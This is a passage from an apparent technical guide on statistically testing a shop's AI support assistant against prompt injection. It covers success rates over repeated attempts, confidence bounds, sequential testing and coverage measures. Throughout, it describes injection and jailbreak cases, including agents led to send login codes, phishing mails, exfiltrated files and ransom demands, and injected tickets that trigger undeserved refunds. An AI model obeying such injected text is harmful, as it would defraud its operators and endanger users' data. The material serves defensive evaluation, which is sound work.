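The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An attacker who reads the assistant's replies and adjusts the next ticket can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

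Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of repeating requests without any attack technique. They sent 50 harmful requests unchanged to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and none succeeded on a single attempt. They then collected 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, an ordinary default, and their judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. One author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. A simple keyword check, which counted any response without a refusal phrase as harmful, put it at 100%.

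These figures differ partly because a judge's false alarms also accumulate over attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks will flag at least one of 25 failed attempts 72% of the time.

### Why the average misleads

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment with AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an agent does simulated office work and comes across injected instructions in the data it reads. The agent used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker had five tasks:

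- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious program
- send a two-factor login code to a stranger
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
- email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand

With one attempt per attack, the average success rate across these tasks was 57%. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

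That is a large rise, but much smaller than the formula predicts. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, the rate over 25 attempts would have been 1 − 0.43^25, which is within a billionth of 100%. The attacks' chances of success must therefore have differed widely, and some must have had almost no chance however often CAISI repeated them. For example, four tasks where the attack succeeded 71% of the time and a fifth where it never did would produce both averages.

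An average also gives equal weight to a harmless email and a ransom demand. CAISI found that the attack that stole and deleted files succeeded less often than others but would do far more damage, while the malicious program was dangerous and often succeeded. The shop should report each attacker goal and its severity separately. An assistant that leaks an image link in 10% of runs and never pays an undeserved refund could have the same average as one that pays undeserved refunds in 10% of runs and never leaks a link, but the two need different repairs.

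Results for later models show the same unevenness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. So some attacks succeeded quickly, while more than a third still failed after 100 attempts.

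### Comparing rates with different numbers of attempts

Published success rates often can't be compared because the testers allowed different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that tested two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B. One method adds a computed string of characters to a request, and the testers judged a single response per request. The other sends the plain request under 49 combinations of sampling settings, eight times each, and keeps the most harmful-looking of the 392 responses. The study reported success rates of 31% for the first method and 89% for the second, and concluded that the second was more effective.

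The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A fairer test would have given the first method 392 attempts as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the sampling settings mattered. They sent each of 100 requests 49 times under each setting to two sizes of Llama 2. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate over 49 attempts climbed as the temperature rose. This is possible because a higher temperature spreads the same average chance over more requests. If two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do, the one-attempt rate and the rate over 49 attempts are both 20%. If instead all ten succeed 20% of the time, the one-attempt rate is still 20%, but nearly all of them succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

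In a further experiment, the researchers sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at the unusually high temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their scores are only roughly comparable. All of these results are for models from 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current assistant would perform, but extra attempts affect a comparison in the same way for any model.

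Before crediting an F1 attack's success to its injected text, the shop's tester should run a baseline by sending a plain, polite refund request for the same expired order the same number of times. If the plain request succeeds just as often, the model is applying the returns policy badly, and a filter for injected instructions won't help.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks most dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that wraps a request in layers of fiction with one that repeatedly rewords it. The rewording method had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it could generate up to 25 responses and the fiction method got one. With five responses each, the fiction method led 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewording method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal. The researchers recommend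 plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, because a single figure doesn't show how fast the rate rises.

Not all language model developers publish such figures. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. A team choosing between suppliers would have had to run its own tests.

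### Predicting the effect of more attempts

Running every attack 1,000 times is expensive, so a tester may want to predict the result from fewer runs. Putting the average one-attempt rate into the formula overestimates the result, as CAISI's experiment shows. Applying the formula to each attack's measured rate and averaging the results underestimates it, mainly because an attack that never succeeded in 100 runs gets a rate of zero, even though it may occasionally succeed.

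Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by modelling how the chances vary. They assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve to the measured successes yields a number α, which describes how many requests have chances close to zero. For large N, the share of requests that still resist after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). From the rate measured over n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is

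rate over N = 1 − (1 − rate over n) × (n / N)^α

With 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, this method predicted the attack success rate over 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the simpler calculation. In one case, attacks that randomly altered letters and capitals eventually broke GPT-4.1-mini's defences on 92.6% of requests. This method had predicted 89.4% and the simpler calculation 77.2%. These attacks were less successful at first than a trained attack program, but overtook it at 15 attempts.

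The same rule, applied roughly to Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5, gives an α of about 0.25. The share of cases that resisted fell from 66% at ten attempts to 37% at 100, so it would fall to about 21% at 1,000, an attack success rate of 79%. This estimate extrapolates from only two data points. The method also needs a varied set of attacks, and its average error rose to 2.9 points when Feng and colleagues used only 40 of the requests. The shop has only 24 prompt injection attacks, so it should measure the success rate over 25 attempts directly.

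### What zero successes show

Suppose the tester runs an attack 100 times and it never succeeds. The true one-attempt rate may be zero, or the attack may be rare enough to have missed 100 chances. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an attack fails in all 100 runs of a test, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 3.0%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The true rate could be far lower, but a team that relies on the test alone can't rule out 3%, and at that rate an attacker with 25 tries has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

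| Runs without a success | Upper bound, one attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 25 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 14% | 53% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

If every test run is clean and an attacker gets as many attempts as the tester made, the upper bound on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 95%. To show that this chance is at most 5% over 25 attempts, the shop would need about 1,500 clean runs.

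If some attacks succeed, the tester reports an interval for the success rate. Five successes in 100 runs give a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%, and 50 successes give about 40% to 60%. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately insecure server. The paper cites a survey that found earlier studies of this kind typically made one to ten runs per model. Five successes in ten runs give a 95% interval of about 24% to 76%.

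Only valid runs count. During Erdem's experiment, Anthropic's service was overloaded and returned 91 errors, which cut short 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's 100 runs. An early draft of the paper counted these errors as refusals to attack. If the same thing happened to the shop and the tester counted the broken runs as passes, 61 valid runs without a success would look like 100, and the upper bound would come out as 3.0% instead of the correct 4.8%.

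### More runs or more scenarios

Running one malicious ticket 300 times can show that this ticket rarely works, but it provides very little information about a ticket with a different pretext. Suppose the tester writes ten tickets and runs each 30 times without a success. Treating these as 300 independent trials gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. But if every possible ticket either always works or never does, repeating a ticket adds nothing. The tester has then made only ten observations, and up to 26% of such tickets might work.

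Real attacks fall somewhere between these extremes, so a test needs both variety and repetition. Repeating an attack in one environment doesn't reveal how often it would succeed in another, as results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

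A clean result over many scenarios is better evidence than a clean result over the same number of repeats of one scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. That bound applies to scenarios like those in the test, but an attacker can look for different ones.

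The main weakness of any average is that attackers can choose which attack to use. Suppose 23 of the shop's 24 attacks never work and the last one works half the time. The average success rate for one attempt is about 2%, but an attacker who finds the successful wording will use only that one and has a 97% chance of getting a refund within five tickets. The shop should therefore report the highest rate as well as the average.

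The highest success rate among many attacks needs checking because it is often partly due to chance. If 24 attacks each had a true success rate of 2% and the tester ran each ten times, the chance that at least one would succeed twice or more, and so appear to have a rate of at least 20%, would be about one in three. A sensible plan is to run every attack about ten times, then rerun 100 times or more any that succeeded or that the model began to obey. The tester should calculate the rates for these attacks from the new runs alone.

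A pass covers only the attacks somebody thought of. After 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that this was no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. If the 6,000 attempts were independent and of the same kind, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%, but that bound wouldn't apply to a better kind of attack.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

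An ordinary test either passes or fails. When the result is an interval, the evidence may also be too weak to support either verdict. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents an agent-testing tool that reports all three outcomes. The team using it sets a minimum pass rate. The test passes if the whole 95% interval is at or above the minimum, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is inconclusive if the minimum falls inside the interval.

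Suppose the minimum is 85% and an agent does its task correctly in 90% of runs. The interval is about 79% to 96% after 50 runs and about 83% to 94% after 100 runs, so both results are inconclusive. The lower end rises just above 85%, and the test passes, only at about 200 runs.

For attacks, the team sets a maximum success rate, and the rule is reversed. For F5 the maximum is 5%. The 11 evasions in 40 from the worked example give an interval of about 16% to 43%, entirely above the maximum, so the classifier fails. Even if no fraud had got through, the upper bound for 40 requests would have been 7%, and the result would have been inconclusive. To show that the rate is below 5%, the shop needs to test at least 59 frauds that the classifier stopped before the attack, and the classifier must still stop all of them under attack. The rule in the test case, which accepts up to 2 evasions in 40,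 can therefore reveal a bad classifier, but a pass doesn't show that the rate is below 5%.

F1 is different because it makes an absolute claim, that no ticket causes a payment on an expired order. One confirmed payment would disprove this, but the team can't prove it with any number of clean runs, so it has to decide when to stop testing. It might agree that 300 clean runs of each attack are enough. The report should then state what the team measured, because readers may take "passed" alone to mean much more. For example, it could state that 24 named attacks each had 300 valid runs against a particular version of the assistant with no confirmed success, which puts each attack's success rate on a single attempt below about 1% with 95% confidence.

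Testing many attacks also produces false alarms. If the shop compares 24 attack rates with those of the previous version and accepts a 5% risk of error each time, there is a 71% chance that at least one will appear to have worsened even if nothing has changed. *AgentAssay* uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which ranks the results by strength of evidence and sets the strictest standard for the strongest. The first result would need an error risk below 5% / 24, or about 0.2%, the second would need one below 5% / 23, and so on until a result misses its standard.

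### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

In sequential testing, the tester reassesses the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough, so the number of runs isn't fixed in advance. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Suppose the shop considers a one-attempt rate of 1% acceptable and 5% unacceptable, and tolerates a 5% risk of error in each direction. The tester tracks the ratio of how likely the results are at the 5% rate to how likely they are at the 1% rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each successful attack multiplies it by 5, because success is five times as likely at the 5% rate. Each failed attack multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, because failure is slightly less likely at that rate. The test fails if the ratio reaches 19 and passes if it falls to 1/19. These limits come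 from the tolerated errors, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

If no attack succeeds, the test passes after 72 runs. If exactly one succeeds, it passes after 112. If two succeed in the first few runs, it fails immediately. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same risks of error would need about 180. If the tester reaches the spending limit before the test passes or fails, the result is inconclusive.

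When a sequential test passes after 72 clean runs, the upper bound on the one-attempt rate is still 4.1%. The test has ruled out the unacceptable rate of 5% but hasn't shown that the rate is as low as 1%. An attacker with 25 attempts could still have a good chance of succeeding at least once, so the shop may need to set both the 5% and 1% rates lower.

The tester must also choose the stopping rule in advance. A tester who calculates an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stops as soon as it looks favourable will pass bad versions more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. Stopping at the first success is fine for disproving an absolute claim, but it estimates the rate very poorly. If the first success comes on the seventh run, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 46%.

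### What repeated testing costs

Bhardwaj tested *AgentAssay* in 7,605 trials, using five models on tasks in online shopping, customer support and programming. The trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each. In the main comparison, sequential testing stopped after 22 runs, while the fixed design used 100.

That saving is close to the best possible, because every run passed. When an agent sometimes fails, evidence accumulates more slowly. To distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop, Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whichever rate is true. That is roughly half of what a test with a fixed number of runs needs. *AgentAssay* gives averages of 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from the formula it prints.

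The paper's estimate of the full cost also needs correcting. It assumes 50 scenarios with 100 runs each, at $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent on a leading model, which comes to $25,000 to $75,000 for one check. A hundred runs is about right for detecting a fall from 90% to 80% if the team already knows that the old rate was 90%. Usually the team has only measured the old version too, and that measurement has its own error. *AgentAssay*'s formula for comparing two measured versions is

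n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and z₁ and z₂ are constants set by the tolerated risks of error, here 1.645 and 1.282. The result is

8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 214

runs of each version. For 50 scenarios that is about 10,700 runs of the new version, which would cost between $53,500 and $160,500 at the paper's prices. The team can reuse the old version's results, as long as the model's provider hasn't changed anything in the meantime.

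The price per run matters more than any of these refinements. At the 3 cents per run that Bhardwaj paid on average, the 10,700 runs would cost about $320. Running each of the shop's 24 attacks 300 times would take 7,200 runs and cost about $216. The real cost would probably be higher because the shop's assistant calls the model several times per ticket and sends it long documents. The shop can check by pricing a few dozen runs first.

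*AgentAssay* also reports a saving of 100%, in a configuration where the tool made no new runs and examined stored traces, the records of earlier runs. Traces are useful for checking what has already happened. If the shop writes a new rule that forbids emailing anyone except the customer who opened the ticket, a script can search last month's traces for violations without any new runs. But old traces can't show how a new version behaves, and the paper says that checking whether a new version has got worse requires running it.

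Another of its techniques reduces each trace to 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its answer was, and tests whether these have shifted. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates detected none. But the pass rate never changed in these trials, and Bhardwaj hadn't yet run the planned experiments with deliberately introduced faults, so the 86% doesn't measure how well the method finds real faults. The evaluation also left out agents under attack. For the shop, a shift in tool use would be a reason to schedule more attack runs, since it can't tell from the 14 numbers whether the assistant has become easier to exploit.

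## Coverage measured inside the model

Coverage is the share of a stated set, such as lines of code, that at least one test has reached. It measures how much the tests exercised, while a success rate describes only the attacks that a team ran. Programmers have long measured coverage of ordinary code, and since 2017 researchers have looked for an equivalent inside learned components.

### Code coverage

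A coverage tool records which parts of a program run during the tests. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that ran. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that occurred, such as the true and false results of an "if". Suppose the shop's refund function has ten statements, two of which run only when the fraud classifier is offline. If the classifier works in every test, statement coverage is 80%, and the tool's report lists the two statements that never ran.

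Code with high coverage can still be incorrect, because a line can run and produce a wrong result that no test checks. Low coverage reveals a gap in the tests, and some industries set minimums. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard for space software, ECSS-E-ST-40C, that requires 100% statement coverage at two of its critical levels.

Code coverage is almost useless for measuring how thoroughly tests exercise a neural network. The network consists of layers of neurons, small units that multiply their inputs by stored numbers called weights, add the products and pass the sum through a simple function. The code that does this arithmetic is much the same whether the network detects fraud or recognises cats. The weights differ, but they contain no statements or branches for code coverage to count. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that for most of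 the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron counts as activated if its output is above a threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons with an output above t on at least one test / all neurons

The formula printed in the paper requires the neuron to exceed the threshold on every test, but the written definition and the algorithm require it to do so on at least one test.

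Suppose the shop's fraud classifier were a neural network with just five neurons, and the tester submitted three refund requests.

| Neuron | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only neurons 1 and 3 count as covered, so coverage is 2/5, or 40%. At 0.25, request B adds neuron 2 and request C adds neuron 4, for 80%. At zero, coverage is 100%. The tests are the same at all three thresholds, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold.

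DeepXplore used coverage to guide a search, altering inputs both to activate new neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement means at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the inputs by hand. In tests on 15 networks, including detectors of malicious PDF files and Android apps, DeepXplore found thousands of errors. One self-driving model steered correctly on a photograph of a road but turned towards the guardrail when the program darkened the image. But Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors.

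### Ranges, boundaries and joint variation

A simple threshold ignores how strongly a neuron responds. In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. Their k-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached, added up over all neurons / (k × number of neurons)

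If neuron 1's outputs ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 5, the three requests reach three of its five sections, or 60%.

Two further measures count outputs outside the normal range. Neuron boundary coverage counts those below the lowest or above the highest training value, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the highest. A request that made neuron 1 produce 1.3 would raise both. Ma and colleagues introduced these measures because ordinary test data mostly stays within the normal range, while errors can occur inside or outside it. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

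All these measures consider each neuron separately, but a network's answer depends on many neurons together. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes alternatives that count combinations of active neurons within a layer, or follow paths of active neurons from one layer to the next. The number of combinations grows quickly. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, each with four possible on/off states.

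NeuraL Coverage (NLC) measures joint variation without listing combinations. It calculates the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer and adds up the absolute values, so a pair contributes more when its outputs vary widely together or in opposite directions. The total isn't a percentage, and it can fall when a team adds a test, because another typical input reduces the average variation.

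### Early objections

Researchers soon questioned how useful these coverage measures were. *DeepGini* (2019) pointed out that a single test usually puts each neuron's output into exactly one section, so almost every test has the same k-multisection coverage. With five sections, that is 20%, so testers can't use the measure to decide which test to run first. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) argued that high coverage doesn't show that a testing method is effective. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reported that ranking tests by coverage was neither effective nor efficient.

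Some of the evidence in favour was also flawed. Researchers saw coverage rise when they expanded an ordinary test set with adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. But almost any new inputs can raise coverage, so a fair experiment needs a control group of inputs with similar alterations that cause no errors.

### The 2026 study of language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) included such a control group in a study of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It tested seven measures: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, the two boundary measures, NLC, a variant of NLC that skips tests which would lower the score, and a measure of causal links between neurons in different layers. The introduction mentions five models and four tasks, while the body lists six models and six datasets. Most of the detailed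 results cover BERT, T5 and Llama-2.

The researchers began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set. The alterations left the model's answers unchanged in the noise set and made them wrong in the adversarial set. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question did not affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

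Across models of Llama-2's type, adversarial texts raised boundary coverage by an average of 22.1 percentage points, only slightly more than the 21.6 points from noise. Without that comparison, the effect of adversarial texts can look large. One attack, for example, raised Llama-2's boundary coverage from 45% to 67.5%.

Across all measures and models, the extra coverage from adversarial texts was only 0.32% according to the abstract and 0.28% according to the running text, while the rounded values in the results table average about 0.23 percentage points. By any of these figures, nearly all the added coverage came from the texts being new rather than from the errors they caused. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it's too small to show whether a test set is good at finding errors.

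The measures were better at detecting diversity. The researchers compared the original 5,000 texts with two sets made from slightly altered copies of a small subset, one the same size as the original and one larger. A useful measure should rank the original set highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. This happened in 26 of 33 configurations (combinations of a measure, its setting and a model) on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. Llama-2's boundary coverage, for instance, was 45% for the original texts, 36% for the larger set of copies and 26% for the smaller one.

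Another comparison used three sets: 2,500 texts from a single category, 5,000 from that same category, and 2,500 from each of two categories. The measures ranked these sets as expected in 30 of 33 configurations. Most failures in the two diversity experiments came from the NLC measures or from low thresholds at which coverage was already close to 100%.

Finally, the researchers used coverage to guide a search for adversarial texts. Their program made random changes to 1,000 starting texts, such as replacing words with synonyms, and kept altering any text that raised coverage. Out of 10,000 generated texts, random changes alone produced 1,589 adversarial ones. Guiding the search by neuron coverage produced 1,604, by strong neuron activation coverage 1,801, and by neuron boundary coverage 1,815. Using all three together produced 2,045.

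The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 4.56%, but its introduction gives 3.35%. The counts in the results table match the abstract, since (2,045 − 1,589) / 10,000 is 4.56 percentage points, and no table contains the lower figure. The gain amounts to 29% more adversarial texts from the same number of attempts, though Ren and colleagues call it slight. The extra computation took about four and a half minutes for classification and over two hours for the generation tasks.

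The six models in the study date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest had 7 billion parameters. The study examined errors such as a misspelling that reverses a classification, while the shop worries most about errors such as an agent following an instruction in a manual to issue a refund. Ren and colleagues leave prompt injection to future work. Their method averages each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. If the shop's prompt has 4,000 tokens and an injected instruction has 20, that instruction supplies 0.5% of the values in the average, so its effect could easily disappear.

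### Coverage of safety concepts

Neuron coverage counts all variety, whether or not it matters for security. Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, or *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), is meant to count only the relevant kind. The method tests whether a language model refuses harmful requests.

The program starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts. For each prompt, it records the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the model's layers compute while processing it. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions in which these lists vary most. Some directions have a recognisable meaning. On one, the highest-scoring prompts were about how to spread fake news or manipulate online reviews, and on another they were about how to make weapons.

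For a new prompt x, the activation of direction j is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts, and vⱼ is the direction. The simplest of the six RACC measures is the share of directions whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. A request for a tutorial on manipulating stock prices activated 14 of the 64 directions, so that prompt alone would score 22%.

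Two other measures adapt top-k and k-multisection coverage to these directions. The remaining three measure combinations by counting, respectively, pairs of directions that one prompt activates together, groups of similar calibration prompts that the tests reach, and groups for which some test lies unusually far from the centre.

Wei and colleagues took a base set of harmful prompts from SorryBench, a public benchmark, and added the same number of prompts of different kinds. The table shows the average change in coverage across three open models.

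| Prompts added | RACC measures | Neuron measures |
|---|---|---|
| Other harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% |
| Rephrased copies | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |

Adding harmless requests, which are useless for this test, raised the neuron measures most. On a second benchmark, ORBench, harmless requests raised the neuron measures by 43.3% and the RACC measures by 2.7%. RACC was less effective at discounting rephrased copies on ORBench, where they raised its measures by 6.7%, compared with 11.0% for new harmful requests.

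The researchers also used RACC and the neuron measures to rank prompts in a pool where half were either harmless or rephrased copies. In the top-ranked half of the SorryBench pool, 70% of the prompts were useful when ranked by RACC, but only 25% were when ranked by the neuron measures, which is worse than the 50% expected from a random choice.

One result seems to conflict with the findings of Ren and colleagues. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of harm categories in a test set from 2 to 10, the RACC measures rose by 52% and the neuron measures by only 1%. But the two studies used mostly different neuron measures, and the simple neuron coverage in *RACC* was already about 98% or higher with two categories, so it had little room to rise.

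RACC's main weakness is its dependence on the calibration set. Coverage was 25% lower for tests from harm categories missing from that set than for tests from categories in it. This shows that the directions carry meaning, but also that RACC could undervalue a kind of attack that the set leaves out. An injected instruction to refund an order may not resemble a request for weapons or fake news. The shop would need to calibrate RACC on examples of prompt injection, and Wei and colleagues didn't test whether that works.

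### Coverage of written requirements

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for testing ordinary code that a language model has written from a description. The method measures how many of the requirements in the description the tests check.

Code coverage can miss a requirement that the code leaves out. In one example, a function should average the whole numbers from n to m, and return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version omits the second rule. One ordinary test runs every line of this version, so statement coverage is 100%. A test with n = 7 and m = 5 would expose the fault, but it wouldn't raise the coverage score because the missing rule has no lines to run.

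Prompt coverage uses a language model's surprise, measured as entropy. If a test T consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ and the description contains the requirements R, the surprise is

H(T | R) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | earlier tokens of T, R)

The less likely the model finds the test's text, given the requirements, the higher the surprise. The program then emphasises one requirement by increasing the model's attention to it, which means giving that passage more weight in the model's calculations. The test covers requirement Rᵢ if

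H(T | R with Rᵢ emphasised) − H(T | R) < τ

where τ is zero or slightly below, to allow for noise. The coverage score is the number of requirements that at least one test covers, divided by the total.

Long tests make this calculation unreliable, so the program instead asks the model whether the test follows from the requirements and uses the probability of a single token meaning "yes". Suppose the shop has an AI system write its refund service from a description, and one test requests a refund of 150 euros without an employee's approval. The probability of "yes" is 0.60 at first and 0.75 when the program emphasises the refund limit. Surprise therefore falls from −ln 0.60 = 0.51 to −ln 0.75 = 0.29. This change of −0.22 is below the threshold τ = −0.1, so the test counts as covering the limit.

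To see whether the measure helps, Tambon and colleagues collected programs with faults that the existing tests had missed. They asked GPT-4.1-nano to write more tests, showing it either the lines of code no test had run or the requirements no test had covered.

| Benchmark | Faults found with code coverage | Faults found with prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 16 of 88 (18.2%) | 43 of 88 (48.9%) |
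| LiveCodeBench | 16 of 68 (23.5%) | 39 of 68 (57.4%) |

The improvement is large, but the coverage measure may not explain all of it. With code coverage, the test writer saw the faulty program. On HumanEval+, its tests made 54 of the 88 faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, but only 16 of those faults produced a proper failure. Many of the tests probably expected the wrong answer because the writer had copied it from the faulty code. A third group, in which the writer saw the requirements without coverage marks, would have shown how much the marks contributed. Tests written with code coverage also found nine faults that prompt coverage missed, so the two are better used together.

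For the shop, prompt coverage could show that no test of the generated refund service checks the 100-euro limit. It doesn't measure whether a language model resists attack or whether the assistant obeys a sentence about that limit in its system prompt. Tambon and colleagues tested prompt coverage only on programming tasks.

### What each measure requires

| Measure | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Code coverage | The application's source code |
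| Neuron coverage | The output of every neuron on every test; for ranges and boundaries, also training data |
| RACC | Hidden states from a few middle layers, and a calibration set |
| Prompt coverage | The written requirements, and any open model whose attention the team can change |

A company that hosts a language model normally returns the model's text but not its internal values, so the shop can't compute neuron coverage or RACC for its assistant's model. Chauvin and colleagues found that even token probabilities are often unavailable. The shop can still measure prompt coverage, because the model used to measure surprise doesn't have to be the one that wrote the code. Tambon and colleagues used open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

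The shop could also run its attack texts through an open model and measure neuron coverage there. This would show how varied the texts are as inputs to that model, but not how the hosted model responds to them. The shop has the fraud classifier's file, so it can read every neuron's output if the classifier is a neural network. Neuron coverage doesn't apply if the classifier consists of decision trees, which have no neurons.

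### What the numbers are good for

The best-supported use is comparing the diversity of test sets. If the shop were choosing between two public collections of 1,000 injection texts, it could run both through the same open model, with the same measure and threshold, and prefer the one with higher boundary coverage. Both sets must be the same size, since adding almost any text can raise the score. Somebody should also read a sample from each, because harmless or irrelevant texts can make a collection look more varied.

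Coverage can also guide a search, as it did for Ren and colleagues. If the shop's classifier is a neural network, a tester could look for valid refund requests that push neurons outside their training range, then check whether the classifier handles them correctly. The tester still needs a separate test oracle to decide what counts as correct.

No coverage figure is enough to show that a model is secure. In Ren and colleagues' study, the 5,000 original texts already activated all of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, yet misspellings and changed words could still make it give wrong answers. A minimum coverage target would also be easy to meet without making the model more secure. If the shop required 90% neuron coverage of its classifier before each release, a programmer could reach it by adding unusual but honest refund requests, which would not make fraudulent requests any less likely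 to get through.

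## Coverage of findings, entry routes and attack techniques

The shop can't read the internal values of its hosted language model, so it can't measure neuron coverage. It can still count the findings from its design review, the routes by which text reaches the model, and the ways an attacker might write that text, all of which are visible from outside. Each count gives a coverage figure that is only as reliable as the list used as its denominator.

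### Findings with at least one test

The simplest measure is

coverage of findings = findings with at least one test / all findings

The four finished test cases cover F1, F2, F3 and F5, which is 4 of the 6 findings, or 67%. Adding the website check for F4 and the attacks through supplier manuals for F6 raises coverage to 100%. It helps to report critical findings separately, because the first four tests alone would have covered only one of the two (F3).

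A weak test counts as much towards coverage as a thorough one. The claim in F6 is that no instruction in a manual causes a refund or an email, but F6 would count as covered even if its only test looked just for refunds. The shop can avoid this by splitting such claims into parts and counting each one separately.

A harder problem is that the denominator comes from the review, so the 100% leaves out the attack that the review missed, in which text in a ticket makes the assistant email customer data to a stranger. Recording a seventh finding would also lower the shop's figure from 100% to 86% until somebody wrote a test for it, even though the team had learned something useful. A manager who rewards a high percentage therefore gives reviewers a reason to stop looking for new findings.

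The shop's 24 prompt injection attacks include the email attack through a ticket because the tester built them by combining goals, techniques and routes instead of going through the list of findings.

### Entry routes

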